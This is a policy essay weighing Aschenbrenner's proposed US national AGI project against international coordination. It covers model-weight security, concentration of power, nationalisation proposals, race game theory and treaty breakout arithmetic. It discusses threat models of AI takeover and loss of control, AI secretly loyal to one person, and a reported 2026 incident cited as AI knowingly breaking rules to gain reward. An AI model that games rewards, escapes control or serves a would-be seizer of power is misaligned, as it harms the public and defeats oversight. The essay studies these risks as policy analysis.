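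Aschenbrenner bases the prediction on how governments behave in emergencies. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government was slower to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, officials set up a committee that took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The committee then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full programme did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow a similar path. The alarm could come, for example, from a model that helps novices make bioweapons or from the discovery of Chinese spies in an AI laboratory.

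Both cases show that the US government can do extraordinary things once it is frightened enough. The bomb also shows that reaching that point can take two years. If AI went from alarming to superhuman in one year, a government that slow would act too late to take charge. A very fast intelligence explosion would therefore make The Project seem most necessary, but also make it less likely to happen in time.

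Most technologies that armies depend on, including steel, electricity and computing, were developed without a Manhattan Project. The internet began with Pentagon money, but universities did most of the work. Those who predict a national project for AI can reply that none of these technologies had a choke point, something expensive and difficult that a government could keep from its enemies. Uranium enrichment was a choke point for the bomb, and enormous computing clusters may be one for AI. This is a good reason to expect the government to guard chips and model weights, but it could do so without merging the laboratories. For example, it could help a company with network security in return for a say in its decisions.

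Aschenbrenner is also sure that officials in Washington will come to see superintelligence as he does, but by September 2026 at least one important official, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, hadn't. When an interviewer asked whether the government should take ownership stakes in AI companies, Michael answered "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more sympathetic to the idea. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

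Repeating the prediction could also affect whether it comes true. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account performative rather than descriptive, because it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This is plausible, but the prediction could also make a government takeover less likely. Companies that fear a takeover have a reason to accept milder oversight, which could remove some of the pressure for one.

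### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should go fast partly because a large lead would let it pause if necessary. At some point in the intelligence explosion, developers may be unable to tell whether their newest system is safe. He thinks they might then have to delay by six months or move a large fraction of their compute to safety research. A country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, but one with a 2-month lead would be 4 months behind, so he expects that it wouldn't pause.

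A country that leads in AI can use its lead to pause for safety work, but it may not be willing to use all of it. If the lead is L months and the country insists on keeping R months, it can pause for at most L − R months. Suppose it wants to keep a decisive advantage. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be enough for that, so a country with a 24-month lead could pause for 18 months. If progress were slower and it took a two-year lead to dominate a rival, the same country could not pause at all without giving up its decisive advantage.

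Moving compute to safety research uses up the lead more gradually. If progress were proportional to compute, a project that gave half its chips to safety for a year would lose six months.

The actual lead is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. Epoch AI estimated that released Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14. If China kept working, a six-month pause would leave the United States anywhere from 2 months behind to 8 months ahead, and the president wouldn't know where in that range the country stood. The United States could keep more of its lead if China also slowed down, but theft could shrink it. If Chinese spies copied the best American model a month ago, the lead is about one month, however far behind China's own laboratories are.

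A government with time to pause may not use it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if the United States centralised AI development in order to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a larger lead. Aschenbrenner himself imagines a moment when the safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay seems prudent, but intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A president seems unlikely to choose the delay in that situation.

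### Whether a crash programme would lengthen the lead

Merging three laboratories of equal size would give a national project three times the compute of any one of them, or about half an order of magnitude more. That is roughly six months' progress on the trends in Aschenbrenner's essay. The gain would come only once, and it would be smaller if the companies had to keep some chips for their customers. Money from Congress could increase it, but Forethought warns that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could reduce it.

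China's reaction matters at least as much. Suppose American companies would reach superintelligence in 36 months if the government left them alone, and China would get there 7 months later. Every number in this table is illustrative except the 7-month gap.

| Scenario | US arrives (months) | China arrives (months) | US lead | US lead after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash programme | 36 | 43 | 7 | 1 |
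| US gains six months, China doesn't react | 30 | 43 | 13 | 7 |
| Both gain six months | 30 | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| US gains six months, China gains a year | 30 | 31 | 1 | China ahead by 5 |
| Bureaucracy cancels the US gain, China gains six months | 36 | 37 | 1 | China ahead by 5 |

If both countries gain equally, the American lead stays the same and everyone has six months less to prepare. China might well gain more from concentrating its chips, because it hasn't done so yet. Forethought expects that Beijing would speed up and try harder to steal model weights, and raises the possibility of a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Some strategists also predict that a state would sabotage a rival it saw approaching superintelligence, a view that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes.

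Aschenbrenner would answer that American progress will alert China to the importance of AGI anyway. He may be right, but then the safest way to lengthen the American lead is to stop theft, which slows China down without giving it much new reason to hurry. Merging the laboratories and announcing a national effort would be much more provocative.

A crash programme also works only on certain kinds of problem. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) use "runway" for the stage at which scientists have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and a massively funded engineering project could do the rest. Before that stage, money is mostly wasted. They argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the problem. Ten years later, scientists could split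 it into tasks, such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses, that different teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas say that a problem that can be divided this way has a large "surface area".

Governments can misjudge how close AGI is. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year pursuing what we would now call AGI, and it was decades too early.

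Levin and Maas suggest several signs of a runway. Researchers can list the remaining subproblems and try several approaches at once. They know how much more compute or data would improve performance. Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights, and experiments give quick results. Insiders also behave as though the goal is within reach, for instance by suddenly raising much more money. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached a runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding.

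That evidence now points the other way. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas put at roughly $80 billion a year for the economy they were writing about. They thought an effort on this scale would be effectively beyond the private sector, but by Stanford's count, private investment in American AI companies in 2025 was more than three times as large. AI research is also capital-intensive, and software experiments usually give quick results. However, there is no agreed list of the steps between today's models and an automated researcher, and much recent progress came from unhobbling, which is hard to schedule.

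There may well be a path to superintelligence, but if there is, companies are already pursuing it with more money than either Apollo or the Manhattan Project had, so government money would make less difference than it did in 1942. The state would mainly contribute things that companies can't buy, such as quick permits for power stations, protection by intelligence agencies, and the authority to make competitors work together.

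### Security, command and coordination

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify The Project. Companies can't defend a data centre against a foreign military or vet staff the way an intelligence agency can. He doubts that any private company could stop China's spies if stealing model weights became their top priority.

Forethought replies that the government could provide or require this protection without merging the companies. Intelligence agencies could help several companies, which would accept strict rules because the profits would be so large. A defender of The Project can answer that a thief needs to succeed only once. If three laboratories each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, there is a 27% chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 27%.

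Centralising might not make the model weights easier to protect, because a national project would be the most attractive target in the world and might employ more people and fill more buildings than the companies it replaced. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the resources and the strongest motive to keep trying. Aschenbrenner's security argument is therefore strong for heavy government involvement but weaker for a single laboratory.

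His argument about command doesn't depend on China at all. If superintelligence is as powerful as he thinks, the chief executive of the company that built it could overthrow the US government. He would rather trust courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, all of which have been around for a long time. The special arrangements that AI companies devised to govern themselves, he notes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.)

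But those old checks depend on people. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a rebellion, because the machines would obey perfectly. The same would be true of an American president, because a general's refusal to carry out an illegal order would not stop a president who no longer needed generals.

Forethought's main objection to a single project concerns this danger, and it gives three mechanisms:

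- Merging the laboratories removes the outsiders best able to catch wrongdoing. Competitors have both the expertise and the motive to expose a rival whose AI is secretly loyal to one person.
- A monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI and less power.
- One project would work more closely with the White House than several would, since there is only one president to pay attention to them. This would leave fewer independent centres of power.

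Good design could help. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. But the people in charge could reverse these policies, whereas companies competing to survive don't need anyone's permission to watch one another. Forethought's best guess is that, for this reason, centralising would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain the question is.

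The best reply is that there may not be many companies to choose from. Aschenbrenner expects two or three leading players at most, and in a fast intelligence explosion one of them could pull far ahead of the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes such a case, in which the first project to build AGI decides whether to give power back to anyone else. If someone must make that decision, there are good reasons to prefer a person whom voters chose. The objection to a single project is therefore strongest if several laboratories would otherwise remain close in capability, in which case none of them is likely to have a decisive lead.

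The remaining argument is about coordination. Each company might be willing to slow down for safety if the others did, but competition could push all of them through the intelligence explosion at full speed. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation could handle this if AI developed slowly, but he expects rules to arrive too late in a crisis that changed every week. Even *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to keep safety standards high. Forethought counters that competition sometimes rewards safety, since companies publish safety research to look responsible, and they examine one another's systems for flaws. Teams inside a merged laboratory might also race against each other.

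The Project's secrecy could also weaken safety work. Researchers at a guarded site would have fewer outsiders to check their results, and a mistake shared by the whole team might go unnoticed. Aschenbrenner answers that safety work in a poorly secured laboratory is worthless, because after a theft the world would depend on the thief's precautions. This is a good reason for securing the weights, but not for keeping the safety research secret. A project could publish its safety methods or let cleared outsiders test its models, although some safety results would also help rivals build better systems.

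### Public ownership without a race

Some people on the American left accept the argument about command and ignore the rest. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says a few oligarchs shouldn't control it. He cites a bill that Anthropic had drafted. By his account, regulators acting under the bill would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

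Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, since France had paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He corrected them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which calls nationalisation "a sovereignty question". He would use the Defense Production Act to nationalise without paying the owners. The courts would be a serious obstacle, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

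Ackerman's and Aschenbrenner's arguments could both lead to state control of the laboratories, but their reasons are nearly opposite. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Ackerman sees AI companies' growing role inside the security state as one reason to seize them.

Some proposals are milder than a full national project. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them, and align their models with democratic values instead of profit (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give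 the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. Board seats would give the government a say in what the companies do, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent spying, and the companies would still compete.

Public ownership has critics on the left and the right. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that employers want AI to make labour cheaper, and that changing the owner wouldn't alter this. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control.

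The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in Buntz (2026), *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, that no one abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, any more than Americans trust the Chinese company Huawei. This matters for The Project because Aschenbrenner's offer to the rest of the world depends on other countries accepting American systems in place of their own.

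### Coalitions without a merger

Two proposals from 2024 keep the alliance and the shared benefits but leave development mostly to companies. Amodei outlined an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of supporting countries. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal.

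Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei doesn't conclude that the government must build the technology, as might be expected from the head of an AI company. But his strategy provokes China in much the same way as Aschenbrenner's, since it openly aims for military superiority by denying China chips.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts safety rules first. Member states would commit to regulating the most advanced AI within their borders, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from developing dangerous systems. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. An international body would set standards, each state would write them into its own law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips.

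Poorer countries would help design the benefits, which could include cash, computing capacity or cheap access to models. O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Subsidised access to a model that runs elsewhere would be safer because the supplier could cut it off, but it would leave the recipient more dependent.

The plan is hard to reconcile with The Project. O'Keefe thinks it probably works best if private companies do most of the frontier development, because governments regulate companies more readily than they regulate themselves. A state building superintelligence for its own security would be slow to let foreign inspectors in, and even slower to stop development if they found a problem. A national project could therefore make it harder for Washington to get other countries to accept common safety rules.

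O'Keefe also leaves open whether only democracies could join, and he notes that China has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. Aschenbrenner would make China wait until it had lost the race. But China is trying to make good chips itself, and if it succeeds, the threat of cutting off its supply will lose force and the allies will have much less to bargain with.

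## The case for international coordination

The case for coordination starts from nearly the same place as the case for The Project. No single author states the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. The first country to have it could gain a decisive advantage over the others.
3. Rival governments know this, or soon will.
4. A government that sees a rival getting close may sabotage or attack it before the advantage arrives.
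5. A race leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligence, and a system that could defeat a foreign army could also defeat its owner.
6. So every country, including the likely winner, would be safer if nobody raced than if everybody did.
7. Each country can become confident enough that the others are holding back.
8. Therefore governments should seek an agreement instead of trying to win.

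Aschenbrenner accepts the first three premises and much of the next two, since he worries about attacks on data centres and loss of control. He could also accept the sixth, because mutual restraint might be better than a race even if it is impossible to maintain. He rejects the seventh because, in Situational Awareness, he expects rivals to cheat.

The disagreement is partly about inspections, but also about motives. If the United States were certain that China had stopped working on superintelligence, it might rush ahead to win, or it might stop too because it considers superintelligence too dangerous to build in a hurry even without a competitor. In the first case, China has to expect the United States to rush ahead, so a promise to stop would do little to reassure it. In the second, each side only has to convince the other that it has stopped.

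### The racers' own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* is the most systematic attempt to show that a country would rather stop racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who want to race: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know about this advantage and care most about their own survival. They don't argue that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive. From the two assumptions, they derive three dangers. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a looser version of the argument against Amodei, saying that if AI is as dangerous as he says, great-power competition over it is reckless.

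The first danger is war. If the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, China and Russia are about to lose their ability to deter it. Either might attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, in the hope that Washington wouldn't answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

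- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
- It keeps the project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres, a lot of power and many researchers, which are hard to hide.
- Its rivals expect to win. But they would only expect that in a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

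Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, the American lead disappears, and if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

This argument is weaker because a rival would also need to know when to strike. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but not whether the model inside is weeks away from superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say the advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, so the clearest warning might come too late. An earlier attack would hit what looks like ordinary commercial computing and would risk nuclear war over a forecast. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power doing this, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game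 in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though those players didn't face the real consequences of war.

The second danger, loss of control, follows more directly from the racers' assumptions. A system that could overwhelm China's army could overwhelm America's too, so losing control of it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this loss is also more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. Such an advantage probably requires very fast progress, since gradual progress would let rivals keep up. Researchers would then have little time to check whether methods that control one generation of AI also work on the next, and competition would pull people and computers away from safety work.

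This derivation shows that loss of control is more likely in a race than without one, but the increase could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 60%. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they later conclude that the probability is high. Aschenbrenner, who thinks people can solve the control problem, could accept the derivation and still want to race.

The third danger is concentrated power, which is also Forethought's main worry about a single national project. If superintelligence gives America a decisive advantage over China, it also gives whoever controls it in America a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army. To prevent a coup, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could work out how to build such a system in secret and in a hurry.

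They have a point, but the danger makes winning less attractive without making losing any better. An American who fears a home-grown dictator may fear a Chinese one more. The same danger comes from any small group that controls a superintelligence, including the managers of a joint international project.

### When a state would hold back

Katzke and Futerman admit that danger alone wouldn't stop a rational state from building superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, even though doing so risks everyone's survival. Katzke and Futerman don't ask governments to be as selfless as the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept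 Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity in the first atomic test.

In this example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make holding back the safer choice for the United States. Suppose that, besides the risk of losing control, going ahead also carried a 5% chance of war and a 5% chance of dictatorship at home, and that Washington considered each as bad as losing control. If the three risks were independent, the total would be about 19%, nearly as high as the 20% risk of holding back without an agreement.

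Katzke and Futerman call this situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country would race whatever the other did. An agreement is much easier to keep in a trust dilemma because neither side wants to cheat unless it expects the other to, so inspections don't have to be perfect.

None of this applies to people who want America to lead in AI for more ordinary reasons, such as economic growth or better conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

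### Higher costs and a smaller prize

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is more harmful than its supporters think, that winning would be less beneficial, and that governments have better options.

They list five catastrophes that a race would make more likely, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI with the wrong goals could take over. People who control obedient AI could use it to seize power. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. People could hand over one decision after another to machines, each time for good competitive reasons, until humans no longer controlled anything important.

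These five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. If a race gave each a 5% chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. But they may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could make misuse more likely, presumably because AI that reliably obeys is also more useful to a would-be dictator.

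Technical work on *alignment*, getting AI to act as its designers intend, deals directly only with the takeover. Addressing the other catastrophes also requires laws, diplomacy and stronger institutions, which faster AI won't speed up much.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment research itself needs powerful AI, both as something to study and as a research assistant, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if competition keeps developers from stopping after a bad result. This is a good answer unless the race also brings in a lot more money for safety. A government that took Aschenbrenner's advice might spend enough each month to make up for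 the lost time.

They doubt that a lead of one generation would be decisive. In their illustration, an AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leading country would have to open up a wide gap despite theft and sabotage. An intelligence explosion might create such a gap, but it would also make the country less likely to keep control of its AI, and without control the country would gain no advantage.

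They prefer cooperation, which could range from common safety tests to an agreement not to build AGI for now. They are less sure about the kind of deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. Deterrence might provide more time, but it could also escalate into war.

They summarise all this with scores for each outcome, which they use to show the order of preference and not to measure anything.

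| Outcome for one country | Score on the racers' view | After counting the costs of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes don't make restraint the better choice. After them, racing and holding back score the same if the rival holds back (3 each), and racing scores higher if the rival races (1 to 0). Only the last change, which raises the score for mutual restraint to 5, gives a country a reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends more on the benefits of cooperation than on the harms of a race. They mention that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race scored below 0 for that reason, a country should hold back even when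 its rival raced, but they set this possibility aside.

### Losing, miscalculating and losing control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the October 2026 "triple risk" paper with Matthew Rendall, and the two papers unsurprisingly agree on most points. The three risks are war, loss of control, and losing the race. The "triple risk" paper mentions concentrated power, one of the main dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*, only in passing.

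The risk of racing and losing is a useful addition to the case for coordination, because people who favour a race tend to associate defeat with staying out of it. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, especially if an American crash programme provokes a Chinese one.

Even a victory in the race to superintelligence might not last. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the arms race that followed America's brief nuclear monopoly brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. A supporter of racing could answer that superintelligence, unlike the bomb, might let America keep its monopoly.

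Rendall and colleagues worry more than Katzke and Futerman do that war could start by mistake. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't easily count AI systems or tell how capable they are. Two countries could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its defences. A country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. None of this requires anyone to believe in superintelligence, so the doubts about a deliberate preventive war don't apply.

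Advocates of international coordination can cite evidence about loss of control that didn't exist when the earlier papers came out. This includes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which they can cite as a sign that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also argue that the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier model today, but as algorithms improve and developers need less hardware, a deal between the United States and China would cover less of the danger.

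### Sharing the benefits and some of the power

Besides avoiding harm, the sharing that *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing* proposes could leave rivals better off than a race would. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag and hunters who go off alone get much less. For the United States and China, the stag would be both the gains from commercial AI and the chance to avoid mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

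A country that might win everything in a race could still do better by accepting a share if the race risks a catastrophe. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, America wins 70% of the time and China 30%. The race is then worth 56 to America and 24 to China, or 80 in total. An agreement that prevented the catastrophe would leave 100 to divide, so both would gain from any split that gave America more than 56 and China more than 24. Without the risk of catastrophe, the race would already be worth 100 in total, so one country could gain from a deal only if the other lost.

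This also shows how overconfidence can prevent a deal, even if both governments fear a catastrophe. If America thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks it has a 50% chance, America will want more than 64 and China more than 40, which together is more than there is to divide. Great wealth might make a deal easier, because a country that is already ten times richer has less use for another doubling. But a government that cares mainly about its rank would still want to come first.

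| | What it might receive | What it would give up | Why it might prefer this to a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Access to inspect Chinese projects, and probably the largest share of the benefits | Its chance to dominate | It avoids coming second, and lowers the risk of war and loss of control |
| China | Some of the benefits, and a say in how others use the technology | Its chance to overtake, and some secrecy | It is behind and short of chips, so it has less chance of winning |
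| Other countries | Money, medicines or monitored access to the best models, and perhaps a vote | Superintelligence projects of their own | They have almost no chance of winning, but a catastrophe would hit them too |

Sharing power matters because whoever controls the AI can cut off its benefits at any time. Aschenbrenner's outer circle of countries would depend entirely on American goodwill. Giving them a veto on military use, or a vote on when to train a stronger model, would make the offer harder to withdraw. Sharing power might also get better cooperation on safety than dominance would. The United States had no serious rival in 1998, yet it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. But sharing power would have a serious drawback for Washington, since a partner that can veto an attack may also be able to veto a defence.

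### Dictatorship, monopoly and delay

The most serious objection from the national framing is that an international agreement could entrench authoritarian rule. The Chinese Communist Party would stay in power, and if the deal gave it advanced AI, it could use the technology to watch and control its own people. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, replies that even a strong fear of permanent Chinese dominance doesn't justify an arms race.

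The objection is strong against sharing superintelligence with China but much weaker against mutual limits. Sharing it would give the Party new tools unless the agreement kept them from its police, a condition Beijing would probably refuse. If nobody builds superintelligence, the Party can't use it to make its dictatorship permanent, although it can still use the AI it has. An American victory wouldn't necessarily free China either, because Washington would have to be willing and able to overthrow a nuclear-armed government, which Rendall and colleagues think could be very difficult.

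Another objection is that a joint body could hold dangerous power. This follows from Katzke and Futerman's own argument, because a superintelligence that gives its controllers a decisive advantage over one country could give an international agency's managers an advantage over every country. Requiring several governments to approve each important decision would make it harder for one faction to take over. But if the agency had a worldwide monopoly, there would be no outside competitor to notice or resist a takeover. I think this is a good reason to prefer mutual limits to a joint project. An agency that only inspects laboratories has no superintelligence to misuse, though it might need to become more intrusive if people could eventually build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

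Finally, slower progress could mean more deaths. Aligned AGI might cure diseases and slow ageing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it's better to have these benefits sooner, other things being equal. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. By this rough calculation, a one-year delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would have to cut it by more than 7.5.

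That is a generous estimate of what superintelligence could do for medicine, and it ignores future generations, so the true thresholds are probably lower. A person who thinks the risk is already below 1% should still oppose a long delay on these grounds. Limits on superintelligence needn't stop medical research with more specialised AI. Katzke and Futerman would restrict only projects at the general-purpose frontier, although the systems those projects build may be the best at medicine.

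### Holding back alone

Few of these writers want the United States to stop on its own. In Katzke and Futerman's example, doing so would double its risk from 10% to 20%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think nobody can be that certain, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race when it holds back.

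They use "racing" to mean making speed the main aim of AI policy, so a government could choose not to race without stopping AI development. It could require safety tests, or decide against a crash programme, while its companies carried on. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would have too small an effect on the race to matter, and might even help. This is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but much less so for a six-month pause, since the average American lead is about seven months.

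Rendall and colleagues support one kind of unilateral action, doing safety research and giving the results away. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder for unauthorised people to use a nuclear weapon. Sharing AI safety methods is riskier in one respect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a weapon more powerful.

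## Whether an international agreement could hold

The case for coordination requires each country to be confident that the others are holding back, and Aschenbrenner thinks no country could have that confidence. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty will also see what it could gain by breaking it. If a lead of a few months could leave everyone else behind permanently, each government will be tempted to start an intelligence explosion before the others can respond, and will expect the others to be tempted too. He thinks this kind of "breakout" is too easy for a treaty to hold. He limits the claim to a tight race and to the early phase around superintelligence.

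Aschenbrenner thinks arms control sometimes works. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much from a secret crash programme. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way.

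The objection is weaker if the race is a trust dilemma, in which neither government wants to cheat unless it expects the other to. But leaders who wouldn't cheat because they feared losing control of AI could never be sure that their rivals, or their own successors, feared it as much. So whether an agreement holds depends a great deal on how long cheating would take and how quickly the others could stop it.

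### How long a cheat would need

One can turn the objection into a condition. An agreement is stable only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time ends when the cheating country has an advantage that the others can't undo, which may be well after it has trained the decisive model. Before then, the others could respond with sanctions, an order to switch off a data centre, or an attack. They could also restart their own programmes, in which case the cheating country's lead would be roughly the time they took to notice and catch up. If a lead of that length isn't decisive, cheating gains little. Aschenbrenner's objection, like his argument that being first would be decisive, is therefore strongest if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

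Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence requires a training run of 10^27 operations, and that a country has hidden 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do almost 10^15 operations a second at best. At about 40% of that speed, the 10,000 chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years. Better algorithms would shorten the run by reaching the same result with fewer operations.

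| When the run starts | Operations needed for the same result | Time on the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
| In two years, if algorithms improve 3x a year | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.9 years |
| In two years, if algorithms improve 6x a year | 2.8 × 10^25 | 80 days |

Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take, or whether more operations alone would produce it. The threefold rate is the historical trend cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development. The sixfold rate represents a scenario where AI has sped up research.

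Today the inspectors would have years to find this cluster. In the last row they would have 80 days, which is less than the 120 days MIRI's draft gives countries just to declare their chips.

A treaty with a fixed threshold therefore gets weaker every year, even if nobody breaks it. The cheat in this example would do best to wait. If it starts today, it finishes in 7.9 years, but if it keeps the chips switched off for two years first, it finishes 2.9 years from now. Switched-off chips are also harder to find because they draw no power and give off no heat. To give the same protection after two years, the limit would have to fall ninefold at the slower rate and 36-fold at the faster one.

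An intelligence explosion would make any limit on hardware ineffective. Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers improving algorithms 100,000-fold in a year. A computing cluster could then do in about 42 minutes what would previously have taken it eight years. An agreement to limit hardware would have to take effect before AI can do most AI research, and the laboratories have already automated part of that research.

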